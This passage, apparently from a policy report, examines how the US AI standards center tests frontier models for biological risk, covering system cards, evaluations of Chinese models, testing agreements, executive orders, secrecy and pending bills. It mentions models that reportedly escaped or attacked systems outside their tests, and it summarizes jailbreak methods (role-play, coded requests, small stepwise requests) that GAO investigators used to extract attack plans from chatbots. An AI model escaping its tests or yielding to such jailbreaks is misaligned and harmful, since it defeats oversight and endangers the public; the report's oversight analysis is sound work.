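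o3 was also a model on which a second opinion would have been valuable. OpenAI uses the label "High" for a model that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and a model with that label must have extra safeguards. OpenAI decided that o3 fell short of it. Three months later OpenAI gave ChatGPT Agent the label as a precaution, and explained that its earlier models had already been on the cusp. It did not include the institute's findings on o3 in its survey answer, so outsiders can't tell from it whether government testers agreed with the company's judgment.

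The best evidence of biological testing by the center is in the system card, a report that OpenAI published with GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The center tested the model's biological and cyber capabilities before release. For the biological tests, OpenAI supplied a near-final version of the model and another that refused fewer requests. The center and government partners, whom OpenAI did not name, examined whether the models could give biology experts technical help in hypothetical scenarios relevant to national security. The tests did not indicate a "broad increase" in these abilities over a "helpful-only" version of GPT-5, from which OpenAI had removed certain guardrails.

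This test was better designed to measure dangerous capability than the institute's multiple-choice questions of 2024. By 2026 the center was using scenarios it had chosen for their relevance to national security, and it had a model that would answer more of the questions. The comparison with GPT-5 also suggests that the center had run the same scenarios on that model, either when OpenAI released it in August 2025 or later as a baseline.

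The finding is harder to interpret because it is relative to GPT-5, which OpenAI had already treated as High in biology and chemistry from its release. A model that adds little to GPT-5 may still be dangerous. OpenAI made a similar point about ChatGPT Agent, warning that increases that look minor one at a time can together cross the threshold. This problem is smaller because the center compared GPT-5.5 with GPT-5, from eight months earlier, and not with GPT-5.4, its immediate predecessor.

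The word "broad" leaves room for a large gain in one part of biology. SecureBio, which tested two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 from April 2 to 9, gave a more mixed account in the same system card. On written questions about biology and biosecurity, the later version ranked first or among the few best models and outscored every human expert. On longer tasks using tools, it did about as well as models already on sale. SecureBio concluded that the potential of such models to help experts with sophisticated planning "remains a critical biosecurity consideration". This doesn't contradict the center's finding, because a model can get better at answering questions without giving experts much new help in a realistic scenario. But the center's sentence is more reassuring on its own than when read alongside SecureBio's account.

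Refusals may also have affected the comparison. The center tested a version of GPT-5.5 with "reduced refusals" against a "helpful-only" version of GPT-5. OpenAI did not explain how "reduced refusals" differs from "helpful-only", but if GPT-5.5 still refused some requests that GPT-5 would have answered, the test would have understated the improvement. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.5, OpenAI turned off its outer filters, but the model itself refused so often on one set of tasks that SecureBio could draw only limited conclusions from those results.

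OpenAI also sells a more capable version, GPT-5.5 Pro, and did not specify whether the center tested it. This could matter because, on a set of questions about hands-on knowledge that people rarely write down, GPT-5.5 scored below the experts' consensus score of 80%, while the Pro version scored 81.67%. On general biochemistry, GPT-5.5 scored 1.35 percentage points higher than GPT-5.4 Thinking, and the Pro version scored 8.29 points higher. Both gains were far below the 30% increase that OpenAI had set in advance as a reason to investigate further.

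The center's test also concerned experts, whereas OpenAI's High label depends on how much a model helps novices. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI described two routes to biological harm that it tries to block. In the first, which defines High, a novice gets enough help to make a known threat. In the second, the model helps an expert make or modify such a threat. The government is well placed to study the second route because its agencies employ people who know what a capable weapons program would need, which outside testers can't easily judge. But the center's result is weak evidence about novices, the group that most of the public research has studied. OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as High regardless, as it had GPT-5.4, so nothing suggests that the center's finding changed the safeguards.

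### The center's own published evaluations

The AI Action Plan requires the center to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models. The first, announced in September 2025 in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. CAISI then evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, and DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026). In July 2026 it published *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), on a model from another Beijing company, and, with UK AISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

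| Model | Published | Main subjects | Place of biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Performance, cost, security, censorship, adoption | Not named in NIST's announcement |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Hacking, software, science, mathematics, censorship | No separate test |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Hacking, software, science, abstract reasoning, mathematics | Part of general science questions |
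| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | The same except abstract reasoning, plus security and safeguards | Part of general science questions, and a test of biological safeguards |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Hacking | None |

The science scores include biology but reveal little about weapons. One set, GPQA, consists of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. The center also used the part of FrontierScience with problems in the style of the international science olympiads, on which DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%. Neither set tests whether a model can troubleshoot work with a virus, and the center did not report the biology questions separately.

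The center combines its many scores into a single measure of ability with item response theory, the method that Ellison and colleagues applied to biology tests. In the GLM-5.2 report, it did this for overall ability and for hacking, and charted the trend in each for American and Chinese models. It published no such trend for biology, so officials cannot use its charts to see how fast Chinese models are catching up in their ability to help with pathogens.

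The test of GLM-5.2's safeguards is the closest the center has come to publishing a result on biological misuse. The center wrote a private set of sensitive biological questions and used them to test GLM-5.2 and several other models, with and without publicly available jailbreaks. It scored how often each model fully complied and how much relevant detail the answers contained. GLM-5.2 answered less often than the other Chinese models, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed, so people who used them gained little.

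The center did not score whether the answers were correct. In biology, a novice who follows a detailed wrong answer may lose weeks, so GLM-5.2 could be more willing to help than American models and still be less useful. The center described its 30 requests about hacking in some detail but disclosed neither the number nor the subjects of the biological ones. That was a reasonable precaution, but it prevents outsiders from judging how sensitive the questions were.

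The center tested the American models with their developers' extra filters in place and GLM-5.2 without any, because a person who downloads an open-weight model runs it that way. The comparison is a fair measure of what users actually get. The center also cautioned that it had tested only how far people could get with prompts. For someone who removes the model's refusals altogether, the important question is how much knowledge the model contains.

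The center's other findings make that question more pressing. It judged DeepSeek V4 Pro about as capable overall as GPT-5, and GLM-5.2 about as capable as GPT-5.2. OpenAI had added filters that check GPT-5's answers on biology, and it bans users who try to get help with a biological threat. If the Chinese models are as good at biology as they are in general, then anyone can download an ability that OpenAI thought needed this protection. The overall scores are a rough guide to biological ability, since they depend heavily on software, hacking and mathematics. A direct test would be better, and the center could run one, because it downloaded both models and ran them on cloud servers it controlled.

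The center and UK AISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 on July 23, 2026, a week after Moonshot AI released the model and before the company was due to publish the weights. They said they could run only a selection of hacking tests because of how the model was hosted. They did not explain why they chose hacking over biology.

### Partners in chemistry and biology

The institute had also looked for outside help in building tests. In February 2025, when cuts at NIST were first reported, it announced an agreement to do research with Scale AI, whose research arm later ran the computer-based trial with novices. The first benchmark from the agreement, DualChem, appeared about 20 months later, on October 28, 2026, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

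DualChem consists of 600 questions on topics such as how to design and make molecules. Experts chose the questions, and reviewers with PhD-level training checked them. The questions could come from an honest chemist or from someone with bad intentions, whereas earlier tests mostly used openly harmful requests. Scale kept the questions private so developers could not train models on them. It tested about 30 frontier models, which got roughly half of the questions right, and the best got about 67%.

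FedScoop reported no score for human chemists, so it is hard to tell whether 67% is alarming. The findings on safeguards are clearer. The models often disagreed with the experts about how dangerous a question was, and they usually answered even when they recognized that a question could serve a harmful purpose. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

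Sehwag also said her team wanted to learn how much uplift a novice could get from a model in chemistry. A model's accuracy is only indirect evidence of that, because uplift depends on whether a person can use the answers. In biology, Scale has measured uplift more directly through a trial with novices. Scale Labs named SecureBio and researchers at Oxford and Berkeley as partners in that trial, but not the center.

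Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the company had asked the government which areas of national security to start with, and the government chose chemistry. He did not say why, but said that Scale could repeat the exercise in any field the government cared about. DualChem does not fill the gap in biological testing, although one of Sehwag's examples, a question about how to synthesize a protein, is close to biology. Someone making a toxic chemical has to produce all of it, whereas a virus copies itself, and growing a virus takes different skills from a chemist's.

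The center may have started with chemistry because it had already arranged for help with biology. *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) reported that SecureBio, where both authors hold senior posts, had obtained a "US CAISI Bio R&D contract". Mueller and Donoughe also reported briefing center staff who were working on biology-related standards. They did not give the contract's value or explain what SecureBio would do under it. The contract is still the clearest sign that the government paid for outside biological work in the year of the cuts.

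The contract ties the center to a supplier that the companies also use. SecureBio wrote the 350 virology questions on which OpenAI tests its models, examines those models before release, and licenses its tests to several developers. For a center with $10 million a year, this is a cheap way to get tests that few civil servants could write. But if the center gave a model the same questions as its developer had, it would learn little that the developer didn't already know, and both would miss any risks the questions didn't cover. The scenarios that the center and its government partners used on GPT-5.5 are more valuable for that reason.

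### Biological AI models

All the models that the center is known to have tested for biology are general-purpose models of the kind behind chatbots, not biological AI models. SecureBio does work in this area. One of its benchmarks, ABLE, tests whether an AI agent can operate protein-design tools. Mueller and Donoughe reported that agents used the tools effectively but applied their knowledge inconsistently over a long series of steps. They did not connect this work with the center's contract.

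OpenAI's test of GPT-5.5 shows how difficult such an evaluation is. OpenAI wanted to know whether a chatbot could add anything to the predictions of a specialized biological model. It collected laboratory results on designed proteins for 43 targets and gave GPT-5.5 five designs at a time, all meant to attach to the same spot on one target. AlphaFold 2, an earlier version of Google DeepMind's protein system, had rated all five as likely to attach, but only one had done so in the laboratory. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time, and OpenAI set 50% as its threshold for concern. GPT-5.5 showed minimal ability to find the right design.

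This was still a test of the chatbot. A test of the specialized model would measure how often its own designs work, which requires laboratory results for those designs. OpenAI could run its test only because it had a private collection of such results. An office without a laboratory would have to buy the data or borrow it from an agency that has a laboratory. If the designs are dangerous, the experiments needed to produce the data may be too risky to run.

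### How much the public record can prove

The table lists the public traces of biological work by the institute and the center since February 2025.

| Date | Model | What the government did | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release in April 2025 | o3 | The institute evaluated biological capability | OpenAI, to the Future of Life Institute |
| The year to September 2025 | OpenAI models, not named | The center evaluated chemical and biological capability | OpenAI |
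| 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | The center and UK AISI attacked the filters; biology not named | Anthropic |
| 2025 | None named | SecureBio obtained a contract for biological research | Mueller and Donoughe |
| Before release in April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The center tested how far the model could help biology experts | OpenAI |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | The center tested the model's readiness to answer sensitive questions | CAISI |

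The center reported only the last of these itself. The public knows that it tested GPT-5.5 on biology only because of one short passage in OpenAI's long system card. Other tests could easily have gone unreported, and the center says it has done more than 40 evaluations, far more than it has published. This short list is therefore weak evidence that the center tests rarely.

There are also good reasons to keep biological results quiet. When the center finds a flaw in software, the company can fix it, as OpenAI did within a day, but there is no comparable fix for the human body's vulnerability to a virus. If the center reported that a particular open-weight model gives excellent help with pathogens, people with bad intentions would know which one to download. The center has published detailed results on hacking, such as the number of steps Kimi K3 completed in a simulated attack on a company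 network, but that doesn't mean it would publish the equivalent in biology.

Secrecy of this kind tends to bias what the public sees, because officials and companies risk little by releasing a reassuring finding and have strong reasons to hold back an alarming one. The sentence about GPT-5.5 was reassuring, and the public can't know whether the center reached less reassuring conclusions about other models. But OpenAI published SecureBio's more worrying assessment in the same document, so it does not seem to have selected outside assessments simply by how good they made the model look.

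The center could, however, name the models it has tested for biology, give the dates and describe the type of test without helping anyone make a weapon. The institute published more than that in 2024, including charts of its scores. Without such a list, outsiders can't check whether the testing is regular. OpenAI has named two tested models, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out a year apart. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 appeared between them, and the center may have tested all, some or none of these for biology.

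A lack of published results is even harder to interpret for biological AI models, because many come from university groups that don't publish system cards or similar documents that might mention a government test. After June 2025, the center advertised for a scientist to evaluate such models, so it probably had little capacity for this work when it took over from the institute.

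## Who decides whether a model is tested before release, and who sees the results?

The developer decides whether the US government tests an American AI model before release, because no law requires companies to submit their models. In 2026 the Trump administration signed up more companies for the center's voluntary testing. It then created a second voluntary system, led by security agencies, that appears to cover only hacking. The results go to officials and developers, and neither has to publish them. In June, White House officials reportedly told the center to stop publishing its reviews of models.

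### The agreements of May 2026

On May 5, 2026, the center announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which Elon Musk founded. It had also renegotiated the agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024 to match Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan. Five large developers had agreed to let the government examine their models before and after release. The announcement did not mention Meta, which also builds frontier models.

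Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for an administration that had favored rapid innovation without guardrails. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, traced the change to Anthropic's announcement that its model Claude Mythos was too dangerous to release publicly because it could find serious software flaws. The center's biological testing may therefore have benefited from agreements that officials wanted mainly because of concerns about hacking.

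According to CAISI, developers "frequently" provide models with reduced or removed safeguards. Staff from other agencies can take part in the tests, the TRAINS Taskforce regularly gives feedback, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. These arrangements suit biological testing, because a model's refusal to answer can hide what it is able to do, many of the specialists work at other agencies, and the most realistic scenarios may be secret.

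The center does not appear to have published the agreements, so the terms that NIST withheld in 2024, such as the length of access, are still unknown. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about testing. Devin Lynch, a former official in the White House cyber office, wrote that the center should publish "what it's testing for, not just who it's testing with".

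The center also said in May that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. It didn't say when the count began or what it counted as an evaluation. If the count began with the first agreements in August 2024, the center averaged about two evaluations a month, which sounds like a lot for such a small office. But a month of work on one model could count as one evaluation, or as several if the center counted its hacking and biology tests separately. The total may also include tests of models already on sale and repeated tests of the same model. It probably excludes the Chinese models that the center downloaded, because the announcement was describing work under the agreements, but the wording is unclear.

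The center also did not say how many of the evaluations covered biology. By May 2026, the institute or the center was publicly known to have tested four models on biology before release: the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1, o3 and GPT-5.5. GPT-5 was probably a fifth. If the total includes the institute's work and counts each model once, at least roughly a tenth of the evaluations covered biology. The real share could be far higher, because the center may routinely test every new model on biology.

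Within a week the announcement had disappeared from the government's website. On May 11 the page returned an error message, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026), and the link later led to the center's own site. The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* reported that neither the Commerce Department nor the White House immediately responded when asked why. The agreements seem to have remained in effect, since the center kept testing frontier models that summer. But the deletion removed the fullest public description of their terms, including the figure of 40.

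### The order of June 2026

In early May the administration was also considering mandatory government reviews of all new models, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Trump decided against them. On June 2 he signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which rules out using the new testing system as a basis for mandatory licensing or approval of AI models. He had called off an earlier signing because he didn't want the government to slow innovation. The time allowed for testing had reportedly shrunk from 90 days in a draft to a maximum of 30.

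Under the order, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials, by comparing the model's hacking ability with a classified threshold. If the model is over the threshold, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days. The developer and the government also choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early and use it to strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure.

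The order's 30-day period comes before the model's release to trusted partners, who may have it for some time before the public does. News reports often describe the 30 days as the period before public release. Thirty days is enough for many biological tests. SecureBio spent about a week testing GPT-5.5. It is too short for a laboratory trial with novices like the eight-week one by Hong and colleagues.

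The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lead the work. They must consult several officials, including Commerce Secretary Lutnick, acting through the director of NIST. The order does not mention the center. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cited a Wall Street Journal report that some officials thought Trump had given a new group work that the center was already doing.

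The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch its mistakes. It proposed adding assessors from government-funded research centers run by outside organizations. These centers do not depend on AI companies for money and already have secure facilities. However, another layer of review would take up part of an already short period. The federation also wanted NIST to publish the criteria for trusted partners, because the order contains none.

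### Whether the framework covers biology

The administration said on August 3 that it had finished the voluntary framework that Trump ordered. Nothing public suggests that it covers biology. The threshold in the order concerns only "advanced cyber capabilities", and *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) described the tests as cybersecurity assessments. None of the three lead agencies specializes in biology. The text is secret, so we can't rule out that officials added other risks, but that would have gone beyond their instructions.

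A chatbot with exceptional knowledge of viruses but ordinary hacking skills would therefore fall outside the framework. This gap may be small in practice, because a general-purpose model that leads in one field usually does well in others. The gap is much wider for biological AI models, because a tool that only designs proteins cannot break into a computer and so would never reach the threshold, however dangerous its designs became.

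Trump's replacement for Biden's memorandum doesn't clearly fill the gap. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary, it provides for possible joint testing with industry as part of securing data centers and advanced AI technologies, but the summary does not mention biological tests.

The center's own agreements are thus the only known way the government tests unreleased models for biological risk. The order did not create a rival to the center in biology, and the complaint about duplicated work applies to hacking. But the order could still draw staff away from biology, since the center has only six small teams. Reuters reported in October that the center plays a role in the new framework, and Transformer had heard in the summer that the role would be "crucial".

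Biological misuse was still a concern while the White House was building a testing system focused on hacking. In September, Anthropic itself publicly reported that it had shut down several attempts by scientists to use Claude for research that might have contributed to biological weapons, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

### Why the framework is confidential

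The White House did not release its voluntary AI testing framework or the testing metrics, or say when companies would start using the framework, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). The text was still confidential in September, and the White House did not respond to CBS's repeated requests for comment. Officials do not appear to have given a reason for keeping the text confidential.

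The order partly explains this, since Trump classified the benchmarking process. If officials published the tests, developers could train models to score just below the threshold, and hostile governments would learn which abilities worry the NSA most. But Trump did not classify the voluntary framework itself, and neither reason explains why the public can't know which risks it covers or which agencies do the testing. OpenAI publishes its definition of High biological risk but not the questions it uses to measure that risk, and the government could do the same.

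The Center for Democracy and Technology, which campaigns on civil liberties and technology, wrote to the White House asking it to publish the framework. The group's Tim Harper argued that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law on these issues. His argument is strong for publishing the rules that companies are asked to follow, but weaker for publishing the tests themselves.

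Neither the administration nor the companies have to release results or even say who took part, so a company's silence doesn't show which models, if any, it submitted. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Axios in September that the company had submitted GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model, and called the process "productive". CBS's account of his remarks does not include what the reviewers examined or found.

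### Who can act on a result

The administration has shown it can act against a model without a licensing system. On June 12 Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend exports of its Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 models and to keep foreign nationals from using them, according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026). The administration said it feared that Chinese and Russian intelligence services might obtain the models and use them in cyberattacks. Anthropic disabled access in response.

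The center, part of Lutnick's own department, had little to do with the decision. Transformer reported that the center's staff seem to have tested the model days before Anthropic took it offline, and that someone briefed Chris Fall, then the center's director, on the model's technical abilities. The decision came out of a struggle for influence among people close to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and several business leaders. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access. The center also had little role when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

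In principle, officials could also issue an export order after an alarming biological test, which would satisfy the National Academies' recommendation that action follow when a model crosses a threshold. There is no sign that they have agreed on such a threshold for biology. An export order also wouldn't address the danger that most worries biosecurity specialists, because it doesn't cover a novice who is an American citizen inside the United States. Anthropic's decision to disable access went further than an order about foreigners required.

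Nobody in the government or at the companies has a legal duty to act on the center's findings. Since Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum, no public rule appears to require that any particular official receive the results of biological tests. The center's partners on the TRAINS Taskforce see some of the work, and developers receive findings they can use to improve their products.

For the NSA's hacking tests, the lead agencies are to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Republican Senator Ted Budd read the order as leaving that choice to the NSA's director. The text is ambiguous, and it may let the director decide only which models are covered.

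### The center's line to the White House

A reported plan to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, under Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, became public in October. Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the center about six months earlier, a senior Commerce official told The Information, according to Reuters' summary on CNA. That would have been around April, when the White House reportedly removed Collin Burns as director.

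On November 8 the Associated Press reported that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials who knew about the discussions and spoke anonymously. The Information instead described a planned transfer of three people. The two accounts may concern the same change at different stages, and neither the White House nor the Commerce Department appears to have confirmed either one.

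Trump has also created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work on AI. He chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, is also a member. The White House told the Associated Press that Trump had asked his council of science and technology advisers for a report on risks, but it did not answer specific questions about the center. No public document appears to place the center under the Force.

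There is a good argument for bringing the center closer to the president's advisers. The Mythos episode showed that a technical assessment counts for little when the people who wrote it are far from the people making the decision. Kratsios has also supported a larger budget. He told a House hearing in July that the center needed resources to recruit talented people for temporary "tours of duty" in government, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Closer links with intelligence officials could improve biological testing in particular, because the testers could learn which groups are seeking a weapon.

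Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the center's findings to please the technology industry. No public evidence shows that anyone has changed a finding. However, Cairncross, one of the center's prospective supervisors, was reportedly among the officials who told it to stop publishing its reviews. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argued that the administration's susceptibility to outside interests undermined trust in its oversight of AI.

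The pressure need not always favor industry. The administration has treated Anthropic as an opponent and reportedly removed Burns because he had worked there. Officials could play down worrying results about companies they like and emphasize those about companies they dislike. This would be especially hard to detect in biology testing, because outsiders rarely see the questions or the scores.

The center's independence rested mostly on custom, although the Associated Press called it an independent division of the Commerce Department. It has always been in a department run by a political appointee, and no law protects its findings. In practice, it relied on its distance from the White House, its own director and its ability to publish. By November it had no permanent director, and both its distance from the White House and its ability to publish were in doubt. Moving closer to the White House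 would be less worrying if the center could still publish enough for outsiders to notice when officials ignored or changed its conclusions.

Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center, told the Associated Press that putting Clayton and Michael in charge frames model safety as a national security matter that needs secrecy and executive discretion, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Biological testing would still fit under that approach, since biological weapons are a national security concern, but the public would probably learn less about it.

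### What the center stopped publishing

The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported on June 9 that administration officials had told the center to pause public reports on its model reviews while they implemented Trump's order. According to Gizmodo's summary, internal evaluations were expected to continue. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

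Budd responded to the report by writing to Cairncross and Kratsios on June 26. In the letter, posted by Senator Budd's office (2026), he welcomed the NSA's involvement but asked them to let the center publish its research "to the extent possible". He praised the center's public evaluations of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which he thought helped American businesses avoid unsafe products. His letter shows that support for publication was not limited to critics of the administration.

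The center still published assessments of the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July. Either the pause didn't apply to Chinese models or officials made exceptions. The center appears to have published no evaluations of particular models after the Kimi K3 assessment on July 23, which is consistent with the Associated Press's statement in November that it had stopped publishing its research.

The Associated Press also reported that Congress began asking in August why the center had stopped releasing reports on the safety of AI systems. In a narrower letter of August 13, Khanna asked about the lack of permanent leadership and about missing information on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026) likewise described the center as having stopped publishing information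 on content manipulation. Khanna's complaint assumed that the center was still publishing something. The omission may also predate the June instruction, since censorship was not among the main subjects of the May report on DeepSeek V4 Pro.

The center has continued to publish guidance, including practices for incidents with AI agents in October and a draft on measuring uplift in November.

| Kind of publication | Latest known example | What happened |
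|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of a new American model before release | OpenAI's o1, December 2024 | Stopped long before the June 2026 instruction |
| Censorship findings on Chinese models | Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | Missing from later reports |
| Evaluation of a Chinese model | Kimi K3, July 2026 | None known since |
| Guidance on testing and incidents | Draft on measuring uplift, November 2026 | Continuing |

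The most important loss for biology came early. Unlike the institute in 2024, the center never published biology scores for an American model. Its only public biological result, on GLM-5.2, came out after the reported pause. The June instruction mattered mainly because the center had begun to produce more serious biological tests and could no longer expect to publish them.

Developers can still describe the center's work in their system cards, which leaves the company being tested to decide what the public learns.

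Congress has had little success getting answers. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote to Lutnick in October that his department had not formally replied to any of her oversight requests in nearly two years. She gave him until November 6, according to the House Science Committee Democrats' *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026). Her complaint covers the whole department, so it doesn't prove officials are hiding anything about the center. Minority lawmakers can do little more than write letters when a department ignores them.

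### Bills on the center and mandatory testing

The bill that has advanced furthest would give the center a legal basis but would not require anyone to submit to its tests. Roll Call (2026) reported that the House Science Committee unanimously approved the AI Security and Innovation Act on June 25, 2026. The bill would rename the office the Center for AI Security and Innovation, its fourth name. The text released by the House Science Committee (2026) gives the Commerce Secretary 60 days after enactment to establish the center.

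The bill would strengthen "voluntary collaboration" between government and industry, according to a summary by the House Science Committee Republicans. A company could still refuse to provide a model, but a later administration could no longer abolish the center simply by announcing it. The bill also calls for a study of whether the center needs more authority and whether it should leave NIST. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it to another department, according to Transformer, because the Commerce Department's job of promoting business can conflict with safety. The Energy Department has national security expertise and supercomputers, and several of its laboratories work on biology, so a move there could bring biological testing closer to experts in the subject.

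The draft Great American AI Act would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish reports assessing the risks of their models and hire an independent auditor to check their compliance, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The center would license the auditors. This resembles the Belfer Center's proposal, although developers would not have to follow their auditors' recommendations. The draft would do more than the committee's bill to inform the public, but the information would come from companies, and the revenue threshold would exempt the university groups that build many biological AI models.

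Other bills stay closer to the current arrangement or address different harms. The first part of the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026), a Senate bill, concerns voluntary standards and evaluation tools. The AI Civil Rights Act of 2025 would require evaluations of certain models before deployment, according to the Congressional Research Service, but as its title suggests, it is not about weapons.

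Pressure for stronger rules grew in September, after OpenAI and other companies disclosed that their models had escaped or attacked systems outside their tests. Ten House members from both parties, including Obernolte and Trahan, asked House leaders to take up oversight legislation at once. They argued that the country couldn't rely on companies' own testing and voluntary incident reports. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* noted that the House was about to recess until after the midterm elections, and that Trump had just called fears about AI a "hoax". None of these bills appears to have become law.

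The latest call for mandatory testing followed an investigation by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. In a report released on November 18, 2026, the GAO said its investigators had covertly tested four popular chatbots: Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. They chose two scenarios, a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the power grid, and randomly assigned two chatbots to each. All four refused at first. The investigators then used known jailbreaks, such as role-playing, coded requests and a series of small, harmless-looking steps. In less than 12 hours, each chatbot produced a plan that the GAO considered viable, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026).

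The investigators did not test biology, and their result doesn't easily apply to it. OpenAI and Anthropic have added filters against biological misuse that may be harder to get past than the protections against plans for a bombing. Making a biological weapon also takes more laboratory skill than the GAO's scenarios did. The investigators assessed written plans, so their tests do not show how much more the chatbots would have helped a real attacker than the internet alone.

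The investigation shows that a government body can publish an alarming result with some care. The GAO withheld its prompts and one location in a bombing plan, and labeled the chatbots with letters so that readers can't match a plan to a company. It did not need the developers' permission because the models were already on sale, and the White House could not tell it to stop because it works for Congress. The center could publish biological results about released models in a similar form if its superiors allowed it.

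Senator Maggie Hassan, the New Hampshire Democrat who requested the investigation, will chair the Senate's homeland security committee in the new Congress. She has promised an early hearing and raised the possibility of mandatory testing before release. Mandatory tests modeled on the GAO's work would measure how easily the public could get past a chatbot's refusals. For tests of biological risk, Congress would also have to require developers to provide versions of their models without safeguards, and would have to decide whether the center, the NSA or someone else should receive them.

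## Could the British institute or private evaluators do the job instead?

If the center stopped testing AI models for biological risk, other organizations could do much of the work. The British AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has a far larger budget than the center and has published much more about what models can do in biology. SecureBio, the non-profit that has a research contract with the center, tests some American models before release. But neither is likely to see everything American agencies know about biological weapons, and neither is accountable to Congress.

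### UK AISI's money, staff and access

The Associated Press comparison of the two budgets implies that UK AISI spends about $80 million a year. On October 24, 2026, the British government promised it another £120 million, or about $160 million, according to CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*. That is 16 times the center's annual budget, though the government may spread the money over several years.

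UK AISI had roughly 100 employees in May 2026, some of them from British intelligence agencies, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Its chemistry and biology team includes virologists, bacteriologists, biosecurity experts and machine-learning researchers, according to UK AISI's *Research Scientist (Virologist), Chem-Bio*, a job notice that closed on September 6, 2026. The team expected to expand its evaluations greatly over the next 12 months. At the end of that September, NIST listed the center's chemistry and biology team as not hiring. Most British offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000 (about $87,000 to $194,000), and the upper figure is close to the top salary NIST advertised in 2025, so Britain's advantage is more likely to be the number of posts than the pay.

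UK AISI tests the most powerful models before release, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Like the center, it depends on companies to cooperate. Anthropic and OpenAI have given it software tools and safeguard details that they do not make public, according to UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. The institute signed a new research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and announced a partnership with Microsoft on May 5, 2026, the same day the center announced agreements with both companies. UK AISI lists no such partnership with xAI, which has an agreement with the center.

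### What UK AISI has published on biology

In December 2025 UK AISI published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which combines results from two years of testing more than 30 models. Until then, UK AISI had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. The report's biology results cover general knowledge, planning an experiment and working out why one has failed.

| Test | Design | Result |
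|---|---|---|
| Biology knowledge | More than 280 private, open-ended questions, on which experts scored 38% | The best models scored up to 60% higher than the experts, or about 61% |
| Troubleshooting | Open-ended questions about failed experiments, on which experts in biology scored 44% | The best models scored almost 90% higher, or about 83% |
| Troubleshooting from images | Three tasks that pair a picture with a novice's question, on which experts scored 42%, 48% and 64% | Models beat the experts for the first time in mid-2025 |
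| Writing laboratory procedures | A score from 1 to 10, where anything below 5 lacks an essential component | Models first wrote feasible procedures in late 2024 |
| Helping non-experts write a procedure | People planned how to recover a virus, with AI or with the internet alone | AI raised the odds of a feasible procedure 4.7 times (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9) |
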